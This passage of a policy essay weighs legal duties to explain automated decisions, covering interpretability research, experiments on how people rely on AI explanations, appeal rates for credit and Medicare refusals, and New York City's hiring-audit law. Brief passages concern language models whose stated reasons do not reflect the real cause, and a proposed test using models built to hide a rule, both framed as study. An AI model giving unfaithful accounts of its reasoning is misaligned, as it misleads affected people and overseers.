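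Some researchers think full understanding may still be possible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more rigorously faithful accounts of parts of models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, as in the well-known case of a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this mostly to fixable flaws in early models. He reports that researchers can interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model, where they had once understood almost none.

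Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, understanding individual neurons would not by itself explain why a model rejected one candidate, which may depend on the combined activity of many neurons. For now, even the companies with the fullest access to the largest models cannot fully explain how those models reach a result, and neither can an employer that rents a model from one of them. A law that required a full explanation would in effect ban the use of these models in decisions about people.

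### How to test whether explanations are faithful

Researchers could settle much of the dispute over methods by training models with known rules, including models designed to hide a rule, and having others explain them without being told the rules. A method that reliably recovered the hidden rules in models as large as those companies use would answer most of Bordt and colleagues' objection. Repeated failure would strengthen Vredenburgh's case for forbidding, in serious decisions, systems that people cannot understand well enough to comply with.

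An inspector could already check whether a bank's refusal letters are accurate. The inspector could pick 100 letters at random, change only the details in each file that the letter says would have changed the decision, and run the stored system again. If all 100 refusals became approvals, fewer than 3% of all the bank's refusal letters would very probably be wrong about what would have changed the decision. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the inspector would have to run the original and changed files several times each and compare the approval rates. The inspector would need a separate test to find factors the letters leave out, such as changing the postcode in every file and counting how many decisions change.

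### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The second dispute is about how people use explanations. Many experiments have tested people who use AI advice to make a decision, such as a loan officer who sees a score with reasons attached. Those reasons could plausibly help them notice when the system is wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explaining an AI system's advice helps people make better decisions. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. With the system's advice, they did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

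A simple, exact explanation can also hinder the people using it. In a series of experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model, whose formula only some of them could see. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But participants who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

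*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions, both of which gave them something to check.

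Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. This probably explains many of the mixed results. An explanation can help if it lets readers verify something quickly, but it encourages them to stop thinking if it only makes the answer sound well founded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that explanations made no significant difference to their joint performance.

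These findings weaken the case for relying on a loan officer to correct a system just because the system gives reasons. They apply less to the refused applicant, who is not tempted to accept a refusal because it sounds plausible. She also knows facts about herself, such as whether she missed a payment, while the participants had no such knowledge of the apartments.

### How often people ask, and win

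The best evidence that people can correct records about themselves comes from credit files. In a US Federal Trade Commission study reported in 2012, about 1,000 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter disputed an error that might affect their credit score, and roughly four in five of those got at least one report changed. The corrections moved about one in twenty participants into a better risk category for a loan.

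These people had free help and a researcher who prompted them to look. Without that support, most people do nothing, even when they have the reasons in writing. American insurers that run private Medicare plans must state a specific reason when they refuse to approve a treatment in advance. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, these insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

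Of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a better result. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, but if the other 883 had also appealed and been only half as likely to win, about 360 of them would have succeeded. Giving reasons was evidently not enough to get most people to appeal, although most appeals succeeded. The figures do not show how many of the winners relied on the stated reason, and most of these decisions probably involved human reviewers.

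Nobody appears to publish comparable figures for explanations of automated decisions in Europe. The outcome of a request depends partly on which employee receives it. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian government on Article 86 of the AI Act, that the employees who receive such requests often do not know how to deal with them. The project produced one manual for companies and another for consumers. Persistence matters too. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, more than five years passed between the first Austrian court ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

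### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest experience with a law that relies on job applicants to use information about algorithms. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The employer must also notify candidates and name the characteristics the tool assesses. It does not have to explain why it rejected anyone. The notice must say that candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

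The city expected candidates to avoid biased tools, which would lead employers to choose fairer ones. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether candidates could find the information. In the autumn of 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
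|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The students found the search frustrating. On average they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Employers had put the documents in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents the students thought might be audits actually were. None of the audits contained enough explanation to help a candidate decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

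The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human judgement. The law may therefore protect candidates at one employer but not at another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". A missing notice may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, sends its notices by email, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply.

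Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a published audit with bad results could help someone win a discrimination claim worth more than that. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 comparisons between groups in the published audits, only nine fell below the level that usually prompts suspicion of discrimination.

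Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by November 2024. They reported that about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although over 98% use software to manage applications. They judged the audits inadequate, partly because many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data. Some employers had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so a candidate rejected one year might not find the relevant audit the next.

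Candidates who did suspect something had trouble complaining. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department received very few complaints over two years, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), and had not checked whether the hotline was passing them on.

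The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's increased funding and staff and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More complaints may follow, but a rejected candidate will not learn from better enforcement why the software ranked her low.

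Local Law 144 is therefore strong evidence against relying on candidates to find notices and interpret statistics, but weak evidence about explanations, which it doesn't require. A candidate who learns only that a tool scored her for "communication skills" has nothing to correct. Yet American lawmakers still prefer notices. Nelson Mullins reports that Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which applies from October 2027, requires a detailed notice but omits an earlier version's duty to state the core reasons for an unfavourable decision.

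### Reasons good enough to contest

Defenders of explanation duties can reply that much of this criticism holds explanations to a higher standard than the law does. The CJEU requires an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision, not disclosure of the formula, and a bank can provide that without knowing what every neuron in its model does. Hospes and colleagues similarly read Article 86 as a right that people often need before they can claim compensation or go to court.

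Human decision-makers are no more transparent. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have affected them. None mentioned position as a reason, so by the measure used for language models they acknowledged the hint in 0% of cases. Courts have always had to work with such reasons. A judge reviewing a loan refusal asks whether the stated reason is true of the applicant and a lawful ground for refusal, not what went on in the loan officer's brain.

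This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all explanations because none is complete. It is a weaker defence of unfaithful ones, because the harm depends on how the person uses the reason. If a bank refuses an applicant over a missed payment that never happened, she can refute that reason even if it was not the real one. But if she spends a year improving the wrong thing, or never learns that her postcode counted against her, the unfaithful reason has harmed her in a way that appealing against it could not undo.

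There is also a case for holding software to a stricter standard than people. A bank can rerun its scoring system thousands of times in an afternoon with one fact changed each time, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision. A biased system also affects everyone it scores, while a biased officer may affect a few hundred applicants. It is reasonable to expect a bank to check its explanations when checking is so easy.

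### How to test whether explanations are usable

A lender could settle much of the dispute over whether applicants can use explanations by running a randomised trial. Some refused applicants would receive only a notice that a system had assessed them, others would receive the main reasons, and others would receive the main reasons, a tested counterfactual and a simple way to appeal. Independent reviewers would fully review a random sample of refusals from each group to estimate how many were wrong. The most useful measure is the share of wrong refusals that applicants got corrected, because a count of appeals would not show whether the wrongly refused applicants were the ones appealing, and a survey would measure only whether people liked the letter.

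For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in appeals from 2% to 3%, a lender would need about 3,800 refusals in each group, which a large bank could collect quickly. Measuring corrected errors would take more refusals, because if reviewers found that 5% were wrong, only about 190 people in each group of 3,800 would have an error to correct. If people who received reasons corrected few more errors than those who received only a notice, the result would support Edwards and Veale's warning about a transparency fallacy. If most of the improvement came from the counterfactual and the easy appeal, lawmakers could require them.

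In New York, researchers would first need a reliable count of the tools in use. The city could provide one by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, even if the employer believes the law does not apply, and by publishing the declarations and audits in one place. Candidates would no longer have to search 19 pages, and researchers could tell whether an employer with no published audit uses hiring software.
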